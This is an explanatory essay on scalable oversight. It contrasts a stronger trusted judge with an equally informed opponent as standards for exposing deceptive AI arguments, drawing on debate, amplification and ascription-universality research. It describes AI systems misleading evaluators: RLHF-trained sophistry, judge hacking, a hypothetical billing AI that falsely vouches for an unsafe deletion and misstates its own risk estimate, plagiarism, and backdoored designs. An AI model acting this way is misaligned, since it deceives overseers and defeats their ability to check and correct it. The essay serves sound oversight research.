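# Stronger Trusted Judge or Equally Informed Opponent: Two Standards for Saying a Deceptive Argument Could Be Exposed

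## What it means to say that a deceptive argument could be exposed

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise more capable AI systems. In most proposals, the capable system gives an answer and argues for it, and a less capable person or system decides whether to accept it. If training rewards acceptance, a convincing argument for a bad answer is rewarded as much as a good answer. Researchers therefore need a way to say that an argument was deceptive and that somebody could have caught it, even when nobody can look up the right answer.

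An exposure standard specifies who would have to be able to show an argument's flaw for the argument to count as exposable. The literature uses two such standards, usually without naming them. Under one, it is an evaluator more capable than the person deciding. Under the other, it is an opponent with the same abilities and access as the deceiver. The two standards classify many arguments the same way and others differently.

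### Why the judge's verdict does not settle it

"The judge was misled" has a plain meaning when there is an answer key, as there was in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could write tests and run the program. After RLHF, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

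Wen and colleagues call the result unintended sophistry because nobody had told the model to deceive. An exposure standard has to cover such cases, since a flaw can mislead a judge whether or not anyone meant it to.

The key itself came from people who were better placed to judge the work. The programming benchmark supplied an average of 34 tests per problem, designed by people with no time limit, whereas the students in a pilot study wrote 2.4 simple tests per program. For the study's other task, questions about a long passage, the key was the combined answer of three to five readers who also had no time limit. Without the key, the only evidence would be that approval rose after training, which would also happen if the programs had improved.

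The judges' stated reasons do not fill this gap. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) classifies the written reasons that human judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical or concrete details were right more often, though few judges gave each kind of reason. No kind of reason protected judges from the biases under study.

Confidence is a little more informative. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that people who were highly confident after reading a debate were also more reliable. But Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained with RLHF, evaluators confidently marked its wrong outputs as correct. Both teams needed an answer key to tell whether confident judgments were more likely to be right.

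Winning the argument also doesn't show that the winner was right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which an AI judge replaces human raters. In preliminary runs without limits on the critic's turn, the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long text. The paper predicts that players will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Carro and colleagues call this kind of failure "judge hacking".

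Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ran into the same difficulty when they first proposed, in *AI safety via debate*, having AI systems argue in front of a person. They counted it as an advantage that no player in their game is assigned to fool the human, partly because "we do not know what that means a priori".

To say that the judge was misled is therefore to claim that someone else, in a stated position, could have shown what was wrong. Which arguments count as exposable depends on who that party is. The judge, working alone with the same ten minutes, could never expose a deception that had succeeded, while an all-knowing observer could expose every false argument, so the term would not distinguish some false arguments from others. A useful standard has to fall between these extremes and state what the party can do, how long it has and what it can see.

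*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have access to a correct answer. An exposure standard can still apply to the steps of an argument on such questions, such as a misquoted source or an inference that does not follow, but not to the answer.

### The two standards

Both standards involve an arguer, who presents a case, and a limited judge, a person or a model that must decide whether to accept it but cannot settle the question unaided. Each standard adds one more party.

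- **Stronger trusted judge:** an argument is exposable if an evaluator more capable or better informed than the limited judge, whose verdict counts as correct, would find the flaw.
- **Equal-access opponent:** an argument is exposable if a critic with the arguer's own abilities, computing time and information, rewarded for winning against it, could show the flaw to the limited judge.

The two standards differ in who decides, as well as in the strength of the extra party. A stronger trusted judge does not have to convince anybody, because its verdict replaces the limited judge's. An equal-access opponent has no authority to decide, so it has to find the flaw and show it to the limited judge, who knows less but must be able to recognise the flaw once shown it.

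Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer questions. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, that paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to the layperson rewards lazy and incorrect answers. One of their test questions asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water, which is the amount it melts into, and the air weighs almost nothing. Under the trusted-judge standard, a wrong answer can be exposed if an examiner who knows physics would mark it wrong. Under the opponent standard, it can be exposed if a second physicist, paid to beat the first, could get the layperson to see the mistake.

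Experiments tend to use both standards at once. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a short story they could not read, while two debaters who had the whole text argued for different answers. Each debater therefore faced an equally informed opponent. The correct answers came from earlier readers, and the experimenters picked questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. The readers with unlimited time served as the stronger trusted judge. Without their answers, the experimenters could not have measured how often the debates led to the truth.

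### Debate, consultancy and amplification

Three procedures come up constantly in this literature, and each has a different relation to the standards.

In debate, two AI systems argue before a limited judge, and only one can win. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

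Consultancy is the comparison condition, in which one AI system argues to the judge without an opponent and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced it and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that ordinary chatbot use is much like consultancy, because a person has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

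Amplification makes a person a stronger judge by giving them many assistants, human or AI, who answer subquestions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person breaks a question into parts, copies of the AI system being trained answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which gives the person better assistants for the next round.

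Debate supplies an opponent, amplification tries to build a stronger judge, and consultancy does neither. Christiano and colleagues state that nothing outside the amplification process measures what a good answer is; the standard is implicit in how the person combines solutions to subproblems. This leaves open whether to trust the amplified judge. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes epistemic dominance as a condition for that trust. One set of beliefs epistemically dominates another if an observer would always defer to the first over the second, whatever the observer learned about both.

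The procedure is separate from the standard, though. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification, and they show how to move each towards the other, for instance by training the part of an amplified system that asks subquestions to catch out the part that answers them. Someone running that hybrid would still have to decide which standard to hold it to.

### Ability, computing time and information

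"The AI knows better than its judge" can mean that the AI is more intelligent, has spent more computing time on the question, or has information the judge lacks. Writers often fail to distinguish these meanings, and the early experiments contributed to the confusion. In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues gave their debaters extra information as a stand-in for extra intelligence, writing that "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'". Their debaters saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters revealed.

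Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that experiments should not rely on hidden text alone, because the gap between people and far more capable AI will also cover reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They therefore tested tasks in which only the debaters could see an article, and tasks such as mathematics and logic in which everyone saw the same material and the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Carro and colleagues also gave their debaters no privileged access to the answers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue and chose non-expert people and lower-scoring models to judge, but concede that benchmark scores are a limited measure of the difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a critic helps a judge who sees both the problem and the proposed answer to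 check them.

Theoretical work gives computing time its most precise treatment. The 2018 proposal assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes, so they cannot differ in computing time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption for the honest debater, which has only polynomial time. This means its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The dishonest debater has no time limit. A protocol meets the paper's definition if, whatever the dishonest debater does, the judge accepts true claims with probability at least c and false claims with probability at most s, where c > 1/2 > s.

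Information is the hardest of the three terms to define. In *Towards formalizing universality*, "better-informed" can describe an agent that has the same data as another but draws more from it, through greater ability or more computing time. For example, finding the prime factors of a large published number can take a very long time, but they follow from a number that everyone can see. Private information, in the narrower sense that the opponent standard needs, is a fact that the arguer has and the opponent can neither observe nor work out, such as how a coin landed when only the arguer saw it.

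It also matters which parties the gap is between. In nearly all of the experiments above, it was between the debaters and the judge, and the two debaters were level with each other. The equal-access standard also makes the debaters level by definition, while it lets the judge be behind the arguer in every respect. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) contains a formal model in which the gap is between the arguer and the opponent. The arguer receives a "witness", a piece of data that proves its claim, and the opponent does not. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model in which the arguer has to announce the witness at the start, so that the opponent and the judge both get it. The witness is withheld for privacy, but a deceiver with a secret would have the same advantage over its opponent.

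### One software change, three arguments

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's billing software and proposes a code change that deletes old customer records. The change is unsafe because under some conditions it will delete records the company must keep, but the system argues that it is safe. The limited judge is a competent programmer with ten minutes to approve or reject it. The argument can go wrong in three ways, each isolating one gap.

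In Case A, the system argues that a particular line checks that a backup of each record exists before the record is deleted. The line only checks that the backup folder exists. It is in the proposed change, where anyone can read it in seconds. The system has an advantage in ability, because it is better at describing code persuasively than the programmer is at noticing a false description. Wen and colleagues found something similar. After RLHF, their model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

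**Case B.** The system reports that it checked several hundred million combinations of dates, account types and settings, lists its intermediate results, and concludes that no combination deletes a record the company needs. One of the steps contains an error. The programmer can inspect the code, the inputs and every step, but lacks the computing time to repeat the work, which would take years. The system itself may or may not be able to locate the error. A long argument known to contain an error that neither side can locate is called an obfuscated argument.

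**Case C.** The system describes the code correctly, offers no long computation, and adds that it expects the change to do no harm. That last statement is false, because somewhere in the processing that produced the proposal, the system rated the loss of needed records as likely. The statement is about the system rather than the software, so reading the change or the argument will not give anyone the information needed to expose it.

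## The stronger trusted judge

The trusted-judge standard works with a single arguer because it depends only on whether a better-informed evaluator would reject the argument. It applies to consultancy and ordinary chatbot use, and it would apply to an AI system too far ahead of all others to have a matched opponent.

This standard also covers flaws that nobody can explain simply. A chess grandmaster may reject a plan because similar positions have gone badly in thousands of games, yet be unable to give a reason that a beginner could check. An opponent in a debate would have to turn that judgment into an argument, but a trusted judge would not. In Case B of the billing example, an evaluator with enough computing time can rerun the whole check, get a different result and reject the argument without finding the faulty step.

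Suppose the programmer thought the billing change was 50% likely to be safe before reading the system's case and 95% likely afterwards, while the trusted judge puts it at 10%. By this standard, the argument was misleading, whatever the system intended, because it moved the programmer away from the trusted judge's estimate. The same test works on a single step, such as the claim that a line of code checks each backup. Testing single steps is useful because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

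All this assumes that the trusted judge's number is the right one to compare with. Most of the theory behind the standard is about what would justify that assumption.

### Who the judge might be

The simplest candidate is an expert with more time. Experimenters already rely on such judges, as Michael and colleagues did with their untimed readers. But human ability limits their verdicts, and scalable oversight is meant for systems that exceed human ability.

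Another candidate is the same person after long reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) roughly defines human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. Such a judge suits questions of value, where a person's considered view may be the best authority. But nobody can carry out the reflection in full, and reflection adds no new data. The programmer in Case C could not learn from reflection alone what went on inside the system that wrote the proposal.

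Amplification could also supply the judge. Its limiting form is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of assistants, each of which is another copy of HCH with its own assistants. HCH can put far more labour into a question than any individual could, but *Towards formalizing universality* raises the possibility that some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally can't understand them, however many people cooperate.

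The judge could also be a more capable AI system. This kind of judge is the hardest to trust, because any reason to suspect that the arguer has learned to win approval also applies to a stronger system trained in a similar way. Sandwiching experiments, which score non-experts' supervision of a model against experts' answers, can test such a judge only on questions where the experts know better than the judge.

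### What an arguer believes

Paul Christiano wrote *Towards formalizing universality* to define a judge that is better informed than the system it judges. The judge, A, is a question-answering system. The system it judges, C, can be any computation, such as a chess program, a neural network or the process that trained one. Comparing A and C requires a way to describe what each believes.

Christiano determines what A believes by asking it. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, that answer counts as its belief. He grants that this method would fail for someone who answered dishonestly, but accepts the limitation because people intend to use A by asking it questions, so its stated answers are the beliefs that matter.

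C may not answer questions at all, and if it does, the answers may be false. Christiano therefore allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to it:

- An interpreter can treat C's outputs as answers in some code.
- An interpreter can assume that C is trying to achieve something and work out what it would have to believe. From a chess program's moves, one might infer that it values a pawn at three tempi, a tempo being one turn's worth of time.
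- An interpreter can look at how C's output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 had the number been composite, then in this sense the program "knows" that 113327 is prime.

An interpreter can also apply these methods to one part of C, or to C under particular conditions. For example, if C gives different answers in Spanish and English, the interpreter can apply them to each language separately.

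Christiano requires the judge to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C, rather than picking one of these methods. By "reasonable" he means roughly that the ascription is not itself "doing the 'hard work'". For example, a program that prints "yes" to every question gets no credit for knowing that 113327 is prime. He calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

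One commenter objected that nobody can, in general, deduce the beliefs of an imperfectly rational agent from its outputs, so the interpreter ends up prescribing them. Christiano's answer to a related question was that he assumes no fact of the matter about what a system believes. He argued that he can be generous in ascribing beliefs to C because adding arbitrary ones does not make C harder to beat. Only real work done by C can make its beliefs accurate. This answer deals well with wild ascriptions, but it does not say which ascriptions count as "reasonable". Case C depends on that, because somebody has to read the system's estimate of the risk from its internal processing.

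### The dominance condition

Christiano introduces a third set of beliefs, those of an observer, and defines "better informed" by whom the observer would trust. He rejects requiring the judge to estimate every quantity more accurately, which he considers unachievable because even a true fact will shift some estimates the wrong way. For example, someone who learns that the sky is dark will think rain more likely, even on a dark day that stays dry.

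Let E₁ be the judge's beliefs and E₂ the beliefs ascribed to the arguer. Then E₁ dominates E₂, from the standpoint of an observer with beliefs E, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The symbols mean the following:

- **X** is any quantity that stays within fixed limits. For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an estimate of X is a probability.
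- **E[X]** is the observer's estimate of X.
- **E₁[X]** is the judge's estimate of X, which the observer may or may not know.
- **Φ(E₁, E₂)** is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the judge's estimate is close to 0.9 and the arguer's is close to 0.2".
- **The vertical bar** means "given that".

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, its estimate of X must equal its estimate of what the judge thinks about X. Given the information in the example above, the observer's estimate of X must be about 0.9. The arguer's 0.2 doesn't change this estimate, because the observer believes the judge has already taken into account everything useful in the arguer's beliefs.

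"Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and "open in the product topology". If each set of beliefs is treated as an infinite table of numbers, a property is open when, wherever it holds, a finite number of entries, each known to within some margin, is enough to confirm it. "The judge's estimate is between 0.89 and 0.91" is open, but "the judge's estimate is exactly 0.9" is not. Christiano adds the restriction because X may itself concern the beliefs being compared. For example, if X is 1 when the judge's estimate of X is below one half and 0 otherwise, no estimate of X can be right, as in the liar paradox. He considers this kind of continuity the minimum plausible condition for avoiding such paradoxes, and isn't certain that the whole definition is right.

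Dominance also depends on how the judge arrives at its estimates. Two computations might produce the same numbers, one by doing a lot of work and the other because someone wrote them in as a guess. An observer who knew this could trust only the first.

### Why trust is part of the definition

Suppose X is 1 if the billing change is safe, and the judge reports 0.9. The observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the arguer has fooled the judge, in which case only one change in ten is safe. In the other 90% of cases the observer takes the judge's figure at face value. The observer should then believe:

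E[X | E₁[X] ≈ 0.9] = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

Dominance requires 0.9, so it fails for this observer. More generally, suppose the observer gives probability p to the judge having been fooled, and thinks the true rate is q in that case. The observer should then believe 0.9 − p(0.9 − q), which equals 0.9 only if p is zero or q is 0.9. Even a slight suspicion that the arguer can push the judge's estimate off the true rate therefore breaks the condition.

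Lowering its report doesn't help the judge. Suppose the judge knows how often arguers fool it and reports 0.82 every time, so the observer agrees with it on average. Suppose also that the arguer's own estimate is 0.1 in exactly the cases where it has fooled the judge, and 0.9 in the rest. An observer who learns that the judge reports 0.82 and the arguer believes 0.1 will move to 0.1, and dominance fails again. To satisfy the condition, the judge would have to report 0.1 when the arguer believes 0.1 and 0.9 otherwise, so it would have to know what the arguer knows. A deceiver can therefore beat a judge that is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out true.

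Another observer without that suspicion could find that the same judge does dominate the arguer. *Towards formalizing universality* accepts this. Paul may find that a debate he judges meets the condition, but he can't say the same of a debate Alice judges unless he believes she knows everything he knows. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano regards this dependence on an observer as an artifact of his approach. He hopes for a better definition based on justified belief, but he sees no immediate way to get one and notes that philosophers have worked on similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

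He defends the subjective version by arguing that people worry about AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad. If C plans to trick the judge, dominance implies that the observer does not expect the plan to succeed. The plan might still succeed, but the observer no longer has that particular reason to expect something bad. This is a sensible goal for someone designing a training method. It is more awkward for an exposure standard, because two people could agree on everything about the billing software and still disagree about whether anyone could have exposed the argument, only because one trusts the judge and the other does not.

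The condition also requires the judge to know everything the observer knows. One commenter gave the example of a random number that the observer has just thought up. The equation cannot hold because the observer knows the number and the judge does not. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, under which learning more about the two sets of beliefs must add nothing to what the observer learns from the judge's estimate. Christiano agreed that a relaxed definition would be better but showed that this one has the same problem.

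In his counterexample, applied to the billing software, the company uses one of two databases, and only the observer knows which. The judge knows that the change is safe on one and unsafe on the other, so its estimate for this company is 0.5. An observer who learned the judge's view of each database could pick the view that applies to this company and do better than 0.5. The judge still has to know which database the company uses.

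### A judge that scales with the arguer

No fixed judge can dominate every computation, because some computations have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of judges, A[C], whose strength depends on the computation C they judge. The family is "ascription universal" if, from a given observer's standpoint and for questions in a given language, A[C] dominates C for every C.

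In the "idealized" version, the trusted judge A[C] depends only on how complex the computation C is. Christiano's example builds this judge from a debate between perfect debaters. One might hope that n rounds of debate would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation, where each round of alternation is a perfect choice by one of two opposing sides.

The "practical" version drops the perfect debaters and lets A[C] use C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A[C] might be a debate whose debaters share weights and activations with the network throughout training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the intermediate values the network computes on a particular input.

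Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares it to a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can run any other's program with a modest slowdown. In the comments he says more specifically that a version of HCH with a budget of kn should dominate the same version with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. Without such a limit, an argument could count as exposable under the standard because of a judge that nobody could build in practice.

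He doesn't claim to have such a judge. He expects a practical version to work only if the corresponding idealized one does, and he thinks none of his suggestions is plausibly universal without an additional mechanism.

### Reasoning that has no short explanation

Computations that work for reasons nobody knows are the hardest to dominate. Christiano's main examples search through programs until they find one, f, that correctly answers historical questions, and then use f to answer new ones. Machine learning has roughly this form. f's record of success is a reason to believe its answers, so a judge that ignored f because it was opaque would be less well informed than f.

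Sometimes the judge can repeat f's reasoning. If f reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", a judge with the historical data can see that the rules explain the data well, conclude that they are probably true, and apply them itself.

The judge's task is harder if f predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. The simulation may contain a lot of information about the people in the room, but nothing in it is labelled as a person. The judge has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that links patterns of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hopes this search will not be much harder than the search that produced f.

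His most extreme example is a program that forecasts the stock market with a matrix, a square table of numbers. Of all the matrices that satisfy certain constraints, some taken from known facts, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number calculated from all the entries) and reads the forecast from one corner. Each row corresponds to some uncertain property of the world, but the program doesn't label them. There is an argument for why the method should work, but it may be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow may be much longer. Christiano does not expect every good method to have a clean argument behind it.

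A universal judge would have to learn to trust the matrix from its record. It would look for a way to match rows to real properties that explained both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts come true. It could then interpret the rest of the matrix as beliefs about the world. If the matrix implied that a plan was harmful, the judge could reject the plan even though no layperson would understand why.

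This is the most ambitious version of the trusted-judge standard, and there is little evidence for it. Christiano calls his discussion "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covers it. He is cautiously optimistic about agents that design other agents, because a judge that understands the designer's beliefs can learn from them why the design should work. He worries much more about opaque computations that "just work".

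### Informed oversight

A judge more intelligent than the arguer may still not know everything the arguer knows. Plagiarism is the usual example. A system asked for an original story can copy one from a book the overseer has never read. The overseer may then reward the copy, even if they are a much better critic than the system.

*Informed oversight*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment, states the problem formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), and B wants A to do as well as it can on U, B's own measure of value. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict whether B's estimate is too high or too low, then from A's point of view maximising the reward is the same as maximising U. The entry warns that this is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A. In the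 plagiarism example, the system that copied the story can predict the direction of the critic's mistake.

One idea is to have the arguer share what it knows. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses Christiano's suggestion that the agent explain each action and receive as its reward the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation would lower the rating. If an honest note about the copied book adds one point for informativeness but lowers the rating by three, the agent gets more reward by leaving the note out.

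Dominance would solve the problem directly. Suppose the overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of the action's value, E₁[U(a)], and the agent chooses action a over action b because a earns more. Let X be the difference in true value, U(a) − U(b). The overseer's estimate of X is above zero, which is itself a permitted piece of information Φ. Dominance then gives:

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ] > 0

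So the observer also expects action a to be better, and would still expect this after learning what the agent believed. The argument assumes that the agent chooses the action with the higher reward, which training may not ensure in unfamiliar situations.

In Case C, the key evidence is the billing system's own internal rating of the risk. If reading that rating out of the processing is a reasonable way to ascribe beliefs, a judge that dominates the system must estimate the risk at least as well as the rating does, and so would reject the change. An idealized judge might reach such an estimate by studying the software so thoroughly that the system's rating would give it no new information. The system's false statement about its own expectations is harder to check. An idealized judge depends only on the system's complexity, so it has no obvious way to check the statement unless the question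 describes the system in detail. A practical judge might check it by examining the system's weights and activations.

Dominance specifies what the judge must know in Case C, but it doesn't give a designer a method for finding that out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later addressed this problem directly.

### Luck, selection and missing knowledge

A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* asked what it means for the observer not to "expect" C to trick the judge, and whether a probability below one half would be enough. Christiano replied that he means something much stronger than a fixed chance of failure. If C is plotting something the judge can't detect, learning about the plot should give the observer no evidence that anything bad will follow. For instance, if C proposes a computer design with a backdoor, and an attack through it would work, a dominating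 judge knows about the attack.

Christiano concedes, though, that C will sometimes trick the judge by luck. C may make an assumption that the judge considers silly but that turns out to be true. The judge then accepts a harmful proposal despite reasoning as well as anyone could ask. Such an argument is not exposable under the trusted-judge standard.

It is tolerable for one computation to get past the judge by luck, but somebody could try a great many computations and keep one that does. Christiano addresses this danger by applying the condition to the whole process, including the selection. Training is such a selection process, so the judge has to dominate the training as well as the system it produces.

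*Nuances with ascription universality* makes the same point with a different example. Suppose a system that deceives its programmers is replaced with a lookup table that lists the output the system would have given to every input. The table gives the same deceptive answers but contains no reasoning, so anyone who looks for beliefs inside it will find none and may wrongly declare it safe. Real systems are not giant tables, but training can build unsafe responses into them without any internal reasoning behind those responses. This could happen through distillation, in which one system trains another to reproduce its behaviour. In reply, Christiano agreed that people should be concerned about the training process. That process can be hard to dominate even though the table it produced is easy to dominate. A practical judge would therefore need to understand the training too, and making the finished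 network fully transparent might not be enough.

The remaining objection is about judges who know less than the observer. Christiano does not think his human-based judges would be universal if the people inside them could receive arbitrarily complex inputs, since some inputs would probably lead people to behave badly. He would therefore restrict what each person sees. But this also prevents the judge from using knowledge and skills that people can apply only to larger inputs, so it no longer dominates from the observer's standpoint. One could evaluate the judge from an "impoverished" standpoint that lacks the same knowledge, but Christiano admits that this risks begging the question. A commenter argued that people should by default distrust a standpoint with less knowledge than their own.

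Christiano answered with an example in which he convinces someone that, if they knew little chemistry, they would expect a certain AI system to produce good outcomes. He thinks that person should be "pretty happy", because even though the system might cause a disaster that any chemist would foresee, they should not expect a safety problem overall. His argument is reasonable if the system's plans are no more likely to go wrong in chemistry than anywhere else. It is much weaker against a deceiver that knows where the judge is ignorant, because the deceiver would look for a plan whose harm only a chemist could see. Christiano says that a judge which is universal only from an impoverished standpoint "may or may not" be good enough, and that he expects the definition to change before anyone builds one.

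The definition was already shifting in the discussion of *Nuances with ascription universality*. That post calls a system universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it, so it compares what a system says with what that same system knows. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, and reported that Geoffrey Irving, then his colleague at OpenAI, was calling a similar property "belief closure".

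Later work on a different problem shows why it matters whether the judge knows what the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies when an AI assistant would let its user switch it off. Earlier theory assumed that the user knows everything the system does, in which case the system can always defer to a rational user. Once the system has private information, it may have reason not to defer, even if the user is rational and both want the same outcome.

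## The equally informed opponent

A trusted judge has to know everything useful that the arguer knows, and someone needs grounds for believing that it does. The opponent standard requires neither. In its strongest form, it counts an argument as misleading if an opponent with only the same abilities and access as the arguer has a rebuttal that changes the limited judge's verdict and survives every reply.

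"Has" means that the opponent could find the rebuttal with its own abilities and time. The rebuttal must survive every reply because a clever critic can make almost any argument look bad for a moment. In Case A of the billing example, the opponent quotes the line of code and points out that this line only checks for the backup folder. The system might reply that another function checks the individual records. The opponent challenges it to name the function, and the programmer can see that there isn't one.

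This can work when the players are far better than the judge, as in the board game Go. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can assess a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than people do, without being roughly as strong. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends and a novice can count the score. If one network plays both sides, the opponent also gets every improvement that the arguer gets.

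The drawback is that the standard depends on the limited judge. An opponent may be able to expose a bad plan only to a judge who can follow the rebuttal.

### The 2018 game

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human decides who won.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure after any of these statements and be wrong. The debate should therefore end when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready.

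Debates can be short because the debaters follow a single line of argument. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii after the opponent suggests Bali loses, because the switch concedes that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive human debaters lose marks for leaving any point unanswered. The critic can therefore go straight to the weakest part of a large argument.

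Irving and colleagues treat their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as something to test in each setting. They played an informal game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it shows to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. If the honest player says that a spot is the cat's green eye, the liar has to call it something else, such as a blade of grass. The honest player can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. Each lie needs another to support it, until the dispute comes down to a pixel that the honest player can reveal. The team found it extremely difficult to lie in this game but left formal tests for later.

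The researchers hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone.

### Moves and replies

To estimate how much such a game could expand the range of questions a judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. H takes the question q and the debaters' statements as input and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice wants H to output yes, and Bob wants it to output no.

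| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With no statements, the judge can settle only the questions it can answer alone (P). With one statement, it can also settle questions whose answers it can check when given a proof (NP). With two statements, Alice needs a statement x that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀.

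The opponent standard has the same form, seen from Bob's side. Suppose Alice has opened with argument x. Bob can expose it if:

∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ …: H(q, x, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 0

Alice's opening argument is exposable if Bob has a first rebuttal after which he can rebut any reply she makes, and so on until the judge rules against her. In a game with a fixed number of moves and no draws, one side can always force a win. Every opening argument is therefore either exposable or defensible, at least for players who can find the best moves.

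PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. The computation may take exponentially many steps, far too many for the judge to follow. But Alice can state what the computer's memory holds at the end and at the halfway point. If the end state is wrong, one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a polynomial number of rounds is enough for an exponentially long computation. The formal proof uses a known theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in the alternating form in the table's last row.

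The method needs a computation with no randomness. If each step of a simulation includes some noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues also stress that the result is an analogy. They don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, and people make mistakes that an ideal program would not.

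### Counting primes down to a single number

The worked example is counting the prime numbers below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is false.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob's choice |
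|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's halves add up each time, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but when a total is too high, the count for at least one half must also be too high, so she would have ended up defending some other falsehood. If she had started with six, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob would have had no way to win.

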